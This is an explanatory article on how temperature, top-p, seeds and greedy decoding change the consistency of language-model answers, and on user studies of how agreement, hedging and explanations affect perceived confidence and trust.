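# How Decoding Settings Shape Users' Perception of Model Confidence and Reliability

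## How decoding settings make the same question produce different answers

A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and a separate procedure picks one. Decoding settings, the best known of which are temperature and top-p, control how this procedure picks. They strongly affect whether a person who asks the same question twice gets the same answer. People judge how confident and reliable the model is by whether its answers match, as well as by what the text says about its own certainty.

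The provider (the company that serves the model) or the deployer (the organization that builds it into a product or service) usually chooses the decoding settings. Chat users rarely see them.

### From scores to words

The small pieces are tokens. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a page of documentation for developers, puts the average English token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature, written T, enters at this point:

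p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's unmodified probabilities. A T below 1 widens the gaps between scores, which makes the highest-scoring token more probable, while a T above 1 narrows them.

If four candidate tokens have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature (T) of 1 are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. At T = 0.5, the top token's probability rises to 86% and the last token's falls to 0.2%. At T = 2, the top token's probability falls to 46% and the last token's rises to 10%. Temperature changes how often the model picks lower-ranked tokens, but not the ranking itself.

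A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as a request for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. In the four-token case, that is the 64% token. In principle, the same input then always yields the same text, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that small differences can remain because servers do not always add numbers in the same order. Greedy decoding also does not guarantee the most probable text as a whole. Suppose one opening token has a probability of 60% and its best continuation has 50%, while another opening token has 40% and a continuation with 90%. Greedy decoding chooses the first opening, which leads to a text with probability 30%, and misses the second, which leads to one with 36%.

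In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave an early explanation of why one might not always choose the most probable token. They gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from that year, the start of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Searching for high-probability text made the model repeat the name of a Mexican university over and over, while sampling from the full set of probabilities produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They attributed the gibberish to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to make a text incoherent.

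Top-k and top-p both cut off that tail. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those. With k = 2, the 64% and 24% in the example become 73% and 27%. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the first two tokens reach only 88%, so the third is included and the rescaled probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The advantage of top-p is that the size of the set adapts, from hundreds of tokens when hundreds of continuations are reasonable to perhaps only one when that token is nearly certain. A low p can also make a system's answers vary less than its temperature suggests. With p = 0.6 in the same example, only the leading token remains, so this draw is as fixed as under greedy decoding even though the temperature is still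 1.

The last factor is the random seed, the starting number from which a generator produces a long, random-looking sequence of numbers. The computer uses this sequence to draw tokens. Say a program picks answer A when the next number is below 0.6 and answer B otherwise. A seed that yields 0.31, 0.72 and 0.55 gives A, B, A every time the program restarts from it. Fixing the seed therefore repeats a particular draw without changing the probabilities. In an example from the provider Cohere's developer documentation, consecutive requests for a random word under seed 45 return the same tokens until a model update invalidates the seed. OpenAI promises only "(mostly) deterministic" output from a fixed seed. Microsoft gives an example of three stories generated under seed 42, two of which share a sentence about a point of light appearing but differ immediately afterward.

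### One question asked five times

Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, and at a temperature of 1 it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If someone asks the question five times, each in a new conversation, the probability that all five answers agree is about 9%. This is the sum of the probability that all five are A (0.6⁵, or 7.8%) and the probability that all five are B (0.4⁵, or 1.0%).

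The temperature formula is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 therefore raises the odds of A over B to the fifth power, from 1.5:1 to 7.6:1. A now comes up 88% of the time, and five repeats all agree 54% of the time. At T = 0.1, the odds are 58:1 and all five agree 92% of the time.

| Temperature | Chance of A on one draw | Chance that five answers all agree | Chance that two people get different answers |
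|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 7% | 49% |
| 1 | 60% | 9% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 54% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 92% | 3% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The model has had no further training between rows, and its scores for A and B are the same in each. Yet it appears undecided at T = 1 and certain of its answer at T = 0.1.

Lowering the temperature can still make answers somewhat more accurate. For example, if a model leans 60/40 between two answers on many questions, and its favored answer is right on 60% of them and the other on the rest, sampling at T = 1 gives a correct answer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and greedy decoding 60%. Accuracy rises by eight points, while the chance that five answers to the same question match rises from 9% to 100%, so the increase in agreement is a poor measure of the gain in accuracy.

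In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a model as consistent on a question when at least nine of its ten answers gave the same letter. Llama-3-8B-instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, was consistent on 50% of questions at temperature 1.0 and on 79% at 0.3. At the lower temperature, its average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.5%, and the share of questions on which it was consistent but wrong tripled, from 7% to 22%.

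Temperature affected larger models much less. Llama-3.3-70b was consistent on 94% of questions at temperature 1.0 and 98% at 0.3, with 80.5% accuracy at both. This fits the fact that temperature has the most effect when two answers are close in probability, whereas a model that splits 99/1 between two answers already gives five matching answers 95% of the time at T = 1. Raising the temperature therefore will not expose every error, since Llama-3.3-70b was consistently wrong on 16% of the questions even at 1.0.

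Other experiments also found less consistent answers at higher temperatures. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) used language models as research assistants on two classification tasks. As temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, the consistency of the model Mistral Large across three runs fell from 0.973 to 0.828 on one task and from 0.911 to 0.611 on the other. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports more identical outputs over five runs at lower temperatures, but no clear correlation between temperature and accuracy.

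Repeatability means that the same input produces the same words each time. Consistency is looser and requires only that the answers be the same in substance. Agreement measures consistency as the share of repeated answers that give the most common one. The distinction between repeatability and consistency hardly matters for one-letter answers but matters a great deal for paragraphs, which is why measures such as semantic entropy compare the meanings of sampled answers and ignore their wording.

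### Longer answers and hidden reasoning

In the 60/40 example, the answer is one token long. In longer text, temperature acts on every token, and the formula no longer gives its effect on the final answer.

Because of wording alone, lowering the temperature can make a model consistently give an answer that it gives less often than the alternative at T = 1. Suppose the model can phrase answer A in three ways, each opening with a different token at 20%, and answer B in only one way, opening with a token at 40%. Sampling at T = 1 gives A 60% of the time. At T = 0.2, B makes up 91% of the answers, and greedy decoding gives B on every run because its opening token is the most likely one.

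An early token can also determine what the model writes much later. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked who the British head of state is. The model names Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024. To find such tokens, Bigelow and colleagues resampled GPT-3.5's answers from each token onward. On one question about an actress, the correct name remained the most likely answer until the 34th token, when the distribution collapsed onto a wrong name.

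When an earlier token determines which answer the model gives, the probability of the last token is a poor guide to how consistently the model will give that answer. Suppose the model chooses between two continuations with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and each then leads to its own answer with 99% probability. The final token would appear nearly certain, even though repeating the question would split the answers about 60/40.

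Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before the final answer. They sample this reasoning in the same way as the answer, so each run follows one of the many chains of thought the model could have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked the reasoning model Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate, running each prompt 100 times with the resume unchanged. Across eight prompts, the model said yes 46% of the time on average. The researchers chose the model and these prompts because the answers varied, so the result doesn't show how common such variation is.

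Users may never see the reasoning that made the answers differ. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers cannot turn off that model's thinking, and the interface returns the thinking text empty by default. With that default, users see only the conclusion, with no hint that the model might have reasoned differently on another run.

Deployers can't always avoid this variation by switching to greedy decoding. *Light-R1* (2025) notes that developers commonly run long-reasoning models at temperature 0.6 and that these models generally do better with sampling. But sampling also made one model's scores vary by more than three points between runs with 16 or fewer responses per question, and it took 64 responses per question to reduce the variation to about one point. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026),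 greedy decoding caused a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to repeat itself endlessly, and its greedy and sampled scores differed by 12 to 18 points. In the same experiments, the gap for Qwen2.5-Math was at most 1.7 points. Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so deployers can no longer make this choice on those models.

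### Probability, expressed confidence, consistency and correctness

Readers easily confuse four things that decoding settings can cause to diverge. The model's probability for an answer is how often that answer would come up at T = 1 with no tokens cut off. Expressed confidence is the certainty stated in the text, in words or as a percentage. Consistency depends on both the probabilities and the decoding settings, while correctness depends on the facts.

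Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model assigns 90% probability to 1932, which is wrong, and 10% to 1934, which is correct. The answer may still read "I'm not sure, but possibly 1932", because the wording doesn't have to match the probability. At temperature 2, the probability of 1932 falls to 75% and five repeated answers all agree only 24% of the time, so answers can be inconsistent even when the model originally assigned one of them a high probability. At temperature 0.1, the five answers almost always agree on the wrong year. At the higher settings, the user occasionally gets the correct year, even though the model assigned it only 10%.

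The gaps can be just as wide on real questions. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) had 38 models answer sixty graduate microeconomics problems, each in four versions, five times at temperature 0. The consistency score is 1 when all five answers match and drops by 0.2 each time the answer changes. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.88 in every version, while accuracy ranged from 44% to 62%. Adding an irrelevant passage to a problem lowered accuracy by about twelve percentage points but barely changed average consistency.

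Akimitsu also asked the models to rate how hard each problem was, a measure similar to expressed confidence. The ratings identified the hardest problems but otherwise barely tracked success. When the irrelevant passage misled them, models with no reasoning mode became slightly steadier, while models that reason by default wavered slightly more. These shifts were only a point or two on a hundred-point scale. The models that wavered more were still more accurate, solving 67% of the clean problems, compared with 44% for the models with no reasoning mode.

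Developers can often observe the first of the four directly, because some interfaces return token probabilities. OpenAI suggests using them, in some cases, to assess the model's confidence in its output. People using a chat window have only the text and whatever they notice when they ask again, so their perceived confidence, meaning how sure they think the model is, has to come from those.

### How a user meets the variation

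A chat interface normally shows one answer, with no sign of the others that the model might have produced. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) collected ten answers from GPT-4 to a logic puzzle about which of three people has an elder brother. The right answer is Clarissa. Eight of the ten answers begin by naming Keira, although she is the oldest in her family, and two of those eight later add that Clarissa has an elder brother. Most of these answers, if shown alone, would read as a plain statement with a reason.

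Users discover the variation when they regenerate an answer, ask the question again another day, or compare answers with a colleague. A single answer gives them no reason to suspect it. In the 60/40 case, two colleagues will get different answers 48% of the time at T = 1 and 3% of the time at T = 0.1.

Asking a question again in the same conversation is not a true repeat, because the first answer has become part of the input and changes the probabilities for the second. If a user asks again weeks later, the answer may differ because of sampling or because the provider has changed something. OpenAI gives developers an identifier that changes when it changes its systems, but chat users who get a new answer cannot tell whether it came from another random draw or a different model. Even researchers may not know the settings. Swoopes and colleagues chose temperature 1 so that ten answers would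 visibly differ, and noted that they did not know ChatGPT's default.

People disagree about what to do when an answer that can vary between runs feeds into a diagnosis, a contract or a decision about someone's benefits. Some want the same question to get the same answer whoever asks it, so that an auditor can reproduce it. Joshi and colleagues instead treat randomness as a signal to measure and control, which means a system should sample several answers and report how far they agree. Others would leave sampling to the provider, because it has tested the model under particular settings and knows where it fails. Still others mainly want whoever sets the decoding to tell users how it works and how much to expect the answers to vary.

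## What people conclude when answers agree or differ

The case for any of these approaches depends partly on how people interpret the variation they see. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants tended to rely heavily on a language model's advice from the first trial (83% in one experiment), even if they had never used such a model. An unhelpful model still persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answer. Reliance fell to about chance only when participants were already very confident in their own answer and were also told that the model kept getting things wrong.

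Outside a laboratory, that kind of feedback often comes late or never. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract clause may not find out for years whether the answer was right. Asking again takes a few seconds, so it's natural to judge the answer by whether the two responses agree instead.

### Two or three answers side by side

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of how people react to conflicting answers. To see how ChatGPT's answers differ in practice, the researchers first asked it 20 questions that people often get wrong, then repeated the question, rephrased it, or asked whether the answer was correct. Most often, only the wording changed. In other pairs of answers, the main answer stayed the same but the supporting details differed, and in some the main answer changed. The researchers built their experiment around changes in the main answer because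 they expected these to affect people's view of the AI the most.

The experiment had 252 participants from the US and the UK. Each answered the question "Which country in Europe has the most Nobel Laureates in science?", read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, then answered it again along with two questions about details. The correct passages named the United Kingdom, and the incorrect ones named Germany. Lee and colleagues got both answers from GPT-3.5 by sending it the same question repeatedly. They edited the passages so that the supporting details matched apart from the country. Passages that gave the same answer were paraphrases of one another.

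Conflicting passages lowered participants' rating of the AI's capacity by 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect. They also raised comprehension, the share of the three questions answered correctly, by 0.13 standard deviations. The comprehension result is less solid because average scores were about the same with and without conflict, and the gain appears only in a regression that accounts for how many passages were correct and which one came first. The gain held for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. One of the three questions was also the original one about Nobel laureates, so the score partly reflects whether people ended up with the right country.

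What participants did with their own first answer is more telling. Among those whose first answer differed from the AI's, 54 of 57 switched to the AI's answer when they saw only one passage or when all their passages agreed. When the passages conflicted, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer. Splitting these totals by the number of passages gives the following:

| What the participant read | Switched to the AI's answer |
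|---|---|
| One passage | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Two passages that agreed | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| Three passages that agreed | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| Three passages, split two to one | 38 of 54 (70%) |

Lee and colleagues left out cases with two conflicting passages because those have no majority. The fairest comparison is therefore between the last two rows, where everyone read three passages. The gap there is 20 percentage points, but its true size is quite uncertain because one of the groups has only 21 people.

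In this experiment, conflict between passages reduced people's trust in the AI, but agreement did little to change it. The table shows that people who read agreeing passages followed the AI no more than people who read a single passage, but nearly everyone followed the single passage, so there was hardly any room for an increase. Agreement didn't raise ratings of the AI's capacity either. Lee and colleagues resampled their data to simulate models that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. People who read one passage gave the highest ratings throughout that range, even at the top, where almost all sets of passages would agree.

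The other is how much people still relied on the passages when they conflicted. Of the 19 participants who began with the right answer and then read only passages naming Germany, 18 gave up their answer. Of the 16 who began with the right answer and read two passages for Germany and one for the United Kingdom, 11 gave it up. The conflict made some people stop and think, but many seem to have simply counted the passages and gone with the majority. One participant was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

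All of these findings come from one trivia question, in a single session, with readers who had nothing at stake. Unlike chat users, participants who received several passages were also told why there were several.

### What readers take from ten answers

The evidence on showing users ten answers is more qualitative. Swoopes and colleagues showed 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students, one GPT-4 answer to a question, then ten answers, then another ten with similar passages highlighted in matching colors. Half of the participants saw the sets of ten first. After each display, participants filled in questionnaires on trust, workload and how human the system seemed. The number of answers had no significant effect on any of these measures.

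That doesn't show that variation leaves trust unchanged. The study had few participants, and it compared ten answers with one, though whether the ten agreed depended on which of four questions a person received. The answers on whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn agreed on the main point, while the answers to a logic puzzle about elder brothers contradicted each other. If people who received the Jupiter question came to trust the model more and those who received the puzzle came to trust it less, the two changes could cancel out in the overall average. Swoopes and colleagues compared question types afterward and found some differences, but with four or five people per question, they treated these only as leads for a larger study.

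The interviews fit this reading. A participant who saw ten matching answers about Jupiter concluded that "the model is very confident in its answers" and guessed that it was drawing on a reliable source. Another said that with the same main answer every time, "I wouldn't even check Google". Both took the consistency to mean that the model was confident and therefore correct, though nothing in the answers expressed confidence. After seeing the mix of answers to the logic puzzle, one participant said, "okay, it has no idea what it's talking about".

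Some participants saw variety as a good sign. One thought that differing answers about who invented the lightbulb showed that the system was "really knowledgeable", since each set brought up more facts, whether or not all were true. Another found the varied answers to the logic puzzle very lifelike. People who had asked for advice on work-life balance were more welcoming of differences, and one said that more answers increased their trust because they could always find something they approved of. So readers can take the same amount of variation as a sign of ignorance or of breadth, depending on whether they expect the question to have one right answer.

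Participants in both of these studies read prepared text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) also watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT live. Each person answered three factual or mathematical questions and could send as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks. In 9 of those, the participant submitted the wrong answer, with an average confidence of about 6 out of 7.

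The participants then repeated the tasks, this time with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of the 47 repeated tasks. It is a little worrying that their confidence changed much more often, rising in 19 tasks and falling in 8. Their reasons for feeling surer included ChatGPT giving the same answer several times, and their reasons for feeling less sure included it changing its answer. Sources and extra information also affected their confidence, so repetition was not the only cause.

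Sometimes a change of answer did lead to useful checking. One participant noticed that ChatGPT first gave 2008 as the year Tesla's first car debuted and later gave 2006. The participant spent three more rounds verifying individual facts and arrived at the correct answer. Another, who saw inconsistent answers to a simple question, said "I don't trust it as much" and submitted a different answer from ChatGPT's.

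### Contradictions inside one answer

In the same paper's large experiment, which had 308 participants, inconsistency also reduced reliance, but the inconsistencies were contradictions within a single response, so the result is not evidence about repeated answers. For example, one response said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half.

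Participants answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta gave an explanation and whether it linked to sources. Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. When Theta gave no sources, adding an explanation raised the share who gave its answer from 67% to 78% when it was correct and from 78% to 83% when it was incorrect. Sources helped people more. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised the share who followed a correct answer from 67% to 73% and lowered the share who followed an incorrect one from 78% to 68%.

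Kim and colleagues found afterward that 3 of the 12 explanations ChatGPT had written for wrong answers contained unplanned contradictions, while none of those for correct answers did. Participants accepted a wrong answer 83% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 70% of the time when it contradicted itself. The drop is similar in size to the one Lee and colleagues found between three agreeing passages and three conflicting ones. But since only three questions had contradictions, some of the drop in Kim and colleagues' study may come from those questions rather than the contradictions.

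A careful reader can catch a contradiction within a single response without asking twice. Greedy decoding would hide contradictions between responses from nearly everyone, but it would still repeat the Brazil answer, with its internal contradiction, every time.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that participants relied less on inconsistent responses from a system called Theta than on consistent ones. Whether the responses were correct had no detectable effect on reliance. Inconsistency reduced reliance more among people who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines. People who think of a chatbot as a machine may be more alert to inconsistency, or may be less willing to excuse it.

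### Which differences count

For repeated answers to affect trust, people first have to see them as different, and their idea of "different" need not match a computer's.

*Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of how similar answers were in meaning with four common automatic measures of similarity. Some of these measures count shared words, while others compare numerical representations of the text. The researchers took 100 prompts, half of them questions about short stories and half real requests that people had sent to chatbots, and had one of three small open models answer each prompt ten times. Then 2,976 people rated pairs of answers on a six-point scale. Each person rated five pairs, and at least five people rated each pair.

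Over all pairs, the measures' correlations with human ratings were between 0.71 and 0.75, where 1 would mean that people and the measure ranked the pairs in exactly the same order. The measures did worst on the real requests, the material closest to everyday use, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.70. For the story questions, the correlations reached 0.91 with one model.

Wu and colleagues also scored how well each answer fit with the other nine. The best existing measure reached about 0.81, and a combination of 16 statistics computed from the model's own token scores did equally well without extra samples. Semantic entropy matched the human ratings less closely than either. These figures are respectable, but in many cases software would still treat two answers as equivalent when a reader would not, or the reverse.

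The raters judged isolated pairs of mostly short answers, averaging about 50 tokens. They didn't say whether they trusted the model, and they never saw all ten answers together. The study therefore provides evidence about whether people notice a difference between answers, but not about what they conclude from it.

Differences in style may affect trust even when the facts don't change. In *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026) gave 31 graduate students a chatbot tutor for 16 verbal reasoning questions. Researchers secretly sent the tutor's replies, which were scripted in four styles: short bullet points with emoji, explanations of four or five paragraphs, disorganized lists, and vague hints without a definite answer. The style changed over the session so that the tutor seemed inconsistent, though it did not contradict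 itself on facts.

Students who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust, with a correlation of 0.62. How much they noticed was essentially unrelated to how many questions they got right (0.07). Srinivasaprasad and colleagues conclude that inconsistency can reduce users' trust in a tutor without hurting their performance.

The survey's design probably inflated the correlation. Students reported whether they had noticed inconsistencies, and then whether "inconsistencies in the AI's responses" had affected their trust. Students who noticed none had little reason to report lost trust, so the two answers would tend to rise together anyway. The study also had no comparison group whose tutor kept to one style. When students chose what had hurt their comprehension, 86% picked the unstructured replies and only 48% picked the inconsistency, which suggests that some disliked particular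 styles more than the switching between them.

In Lee and colleagues' study, 40 of the 42 people who read agreeing passages switched to the AI's answer, even though the passages were paraphrases that differed in wording throughout. Rewording alone evidently did not put those readers off, but changes in format, length and directness, as with the tutor, might. A higher temperature changes phrasing and structure more readily than it changes an answer the model strongly favors. If such changes do put users off, a deployer could lose their trust over variation that has nothing to do with whether the answers are right.

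Although the researchers had built the whole session around inconsistencies, the students did not notice many, either. They rated how often they had seen them at 1.97 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

### How consistency compares with other cues

A single answer also contains cues about confidence, and some of these have better evidence behind them than consistency does. The most obvious cue is wording that expresses certainty or doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some participants, half of the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer was identical, and the hedges appeared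 at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong.

First-person hedging lowered the share of questions on which people gave the engine's answer from 81% to 75%, and their confidence in its answers from 3.95 to 3.66 out of 5. It also raised their accuracy from 64% to 73%, close to the 74% for people who searched on their own without AI. Random hedges could improve accuracy only because the engine was so often wrong. With a more accurate engine, they would also have led people to reject many correct answers. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant compared with no hedging.

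Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 participants to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct after reading only its explanation. The researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that expressed one of three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). Participants' estimates rose with each step in certainty for all three models tested. They also rose with the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with 34 for its short ones.

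The extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Discrimination was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a statement of certainty. It was about 0.6 with the models' default explanations, while the models' own token probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The token probabilities contained information about likely errors that was missing from the default explanations. When the researchers kept only cases where the stated certainty matched those probabilities, people's calibration and discrimination both improved.

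Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, extended the comparison to reasoning models. People judged answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. They called 57% of the answers correct when they saw the answer alone, 65% when they also saw the model's reasoning, and 66% with an explanation written afterward to justify the answer. Palod and colleagues describe the reasoning and explanations as persuasive but not informative, though their results are somewhat more favorable. Participants' judgments were right 60% of the time with the reasoning and 54% without it, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest when people saw no explanation. With only 25 people in each group, the study doesn't firmly support either interpretation.

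Cues other than wording can also affect how reliable an answer seems. On a French government website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, the software randomly either replayed a stored answer all at once or streamed a new one as the model wrote it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared votes on the same text delivered both ways. The text won 57% of its decisive votes when streamed and 29% when it appeared all at once, and voters more often called it incorrect when it appeared all at once. A stored answer may therefore look less reliable because of how it is delivered, even though it repeats exactly.

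| What readers saw | What was measured | Without it | With it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three passages contradicting the other two | Switched to the AI's majority answer | 90% | 70% | Lee and colleagues |
| A contradiction inside the explanation for a wrong answer | Gave the AI's wrong answer | 83% | 70% | Kim and colleagues, 2025 |
| First-person hedging in half of the answers | Gave the AI's answer | 81% | 75% | Kim and colleagues, 2024 |
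| An explanation justifying the answer | Judged the answer correct | 57% | 66% | Palod and colleagues |
| Stored text shown all at once | Chose the answer in a decisive vote | 57% | 29% | Chen and colleagues |

In the table, conflict between answers has an effect in roughly the same range as better-studied cues in the text. The numbers can't be used to rank the cues, because the first row covers only people who had started with a different answer, the third mixes hedged and unhedged answers, and the last measures a choice between two chatbots rather than a judgment about one.

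Consistency is nevertheless a separate cue, because it can change while each answer sounds equally confident. If a model writes "I am sure the answer is Germany" and, on the next run, "I am sure the answer is the United Kingdom", it expresses high confidence both times, and only comparing the two answers gives a reader reason to doubt them. Consistency could not have affected the results of the experiments on hedging and length, because each participant saw only one response per question.

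None of these experiments combined hedging and agreement between answers, for instance by showing people conflicting answers with and without hedges, so it is unknown which cue has more influence when they point in different directions. A hedge might reduce the effect of a later contradiction, since the reader had a warning. Ten identical hedged answers might also seem confident, since some participants took repetition itself as a sign of certainty.

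### From staged conflicts to temperature

Testing how decoding settings affect perceived confidence would require an experiment that varies temperature and measures trust. None of the studies above did this, and a limited search found no other that had. Swoopes and colleagues kept temperature at 1 throughout. Wu and colleagues left their models on default settings. Lee and colleagues controlled the conflicts directly by choosing which passages each person read. These results would support a claim such as "lowering the temperature makes users more trusting" only if several further assumptions held.

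Temperature can affect what users conclude in this way only if it changes how often answers conflict in substance and users see more than one answer. The multiple-choice tests by Pinhanez and colleagues showed that temperature changes the rate of conflict for some models and hardly at all for others. Lee and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation of the effect on users who see several answers. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Three independent answers would then conflict 72% of the time, compared with 5% at a temperature of 0.1. If people who disagree with the model switch to its majority answer at the rates Lee and colleagues found (70% when three answers conflict and 90% when they agree), about 76% of them would switch at the higher temperature and 89% at the lower one.

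That 13-point difference assumes that everyone asks three times. If only one user in ten does and the others accept the first answer, the difference shrinks to a little over one point. The example also uses a question for which the model's leading answers have nearly equal probability. Lowering the temperature would change very little on a question where one answer is already much more probable than the rest.

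Users must also notice the conflict. Lee and colleagues placed the passages side by side, and Swoopes and colleagues told participants to imagine having asked the same question ten times. In ordinary use, the first answer may be a week old or on a colleague's screen. The students with the inconsistent tutor reported seeing few inconsistencies within a single session, and longer gaps between answers would presumably make them harder to spot.

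For differing answers to make a model seem less confident, users also have to attribute the differences to the model's uncertainty. Experiments offer them no other explanation, but in practice they may suspect an update or their own phrasing. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants thought the AI had become confused by conflicting information or had retrieved the wrong facts. They had little idea that it draws each word from a set of probabilities. How people explain the variation could affect what they do next, and telling them about the settings might change their explanation.

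Finally, these reactions may not carry over to people with more knowledge and more to lose. The participants in these studies were mostly online survey workers and students, answering questions they had not chosen. A pharmacist who gets two different doses for the same drug would probably do more than count how often each one appears, though a patient might not. Staged experiments also remove a selection effect, because people who choose to ask a question twice are likely to have been in doubt already.

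Besides changing how often answers conflict, temperature also affects wording, sometimes accuracy, and possibly how often an answer contains a hedge or a contradiction. Each of these can affect trust by itself. A direct test would randomly assign users to different temperatures, let them choose whether to repeat questions as they normally would, and record how sure they thought the model was. It would need to score reliance on correct and incorrect answers separately. Otherwise, a setting that made people follow the model more would look like an improvement even if they were mostly following its mistakes.

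## The case for giving the same answer every time

People who want fixed output mostly argue from what institutions owe the people they make decisions about. Suppose a bank uses a language model to help decide on loans. Two applicants with the same income, debts and payment history should get the same decision, and the bank would struggle to defend a refusal that depended on a randomly drawn number. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) makes this case for finance, and adds that regulators may examine a decision months or years later, so the bank has to be able to reproduce it.

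A log of past outputs shows an examiner what the system wrote. Replaying the decision also checks whether the stored prompt, data and model produce that output, which matters if anyone suspects the log is wrong or someone edited it.

Repeatability also makes a system easier to test. An examiner might change only an applicant's postal code to see whether it affects the decision. If the model samples its answers, the decision may change even when the application stays the same, so a single changed decision is little evidence that the postal code mattered. On a repeatable system, the new postal code must have caused the change. Programmers also need repeatability to track down faults. Khatchadourian and Franco mention a fault that Anthropic reported in September 2025, in which a miscompiled sampling routine produced odd output only when the server was handling certain numbers of requests at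 once.

### Why temperature 0 does not give repeatable output

On most servers, setting the temperature to 0 isn't enough to get fixed output. The reason starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three digits, adding 100, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 from left to right gives 100, because 100.3 rounds to 100 each time. Adding them in pairs gives 100 and 0.6, which sum to 100.6 and round to 101. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported 102 different totals from adding one list of eight numbers in different orders.

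A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, and the serving software chooses the order that runs fastest. That choice depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two processors. When a request is alone, the software splits its four numbers between the processors, and each adds a pair. When the batch has four requests, there is enough work to keep both processors busy without splitting any request, so each processor takes whole requests and adds each one's numbers straight through. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service.

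Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which processors finish their work, which engineers had often blamed for varying answers, doesn't affect the ordinary running of a language model. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would produce exactly the same outputs. But a user controls only one of those requests and can't see the rest.

These tiny differences usually have no effect because the leading token is well ahead of the next one, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case 280 tokens into an answer, when a score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 and two tokens switched rank. That is the smallest step that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent at that size. The cause was a routine whose results varied even when the request ran alone, so other people's traffic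 is a major source of variation but not the only one.

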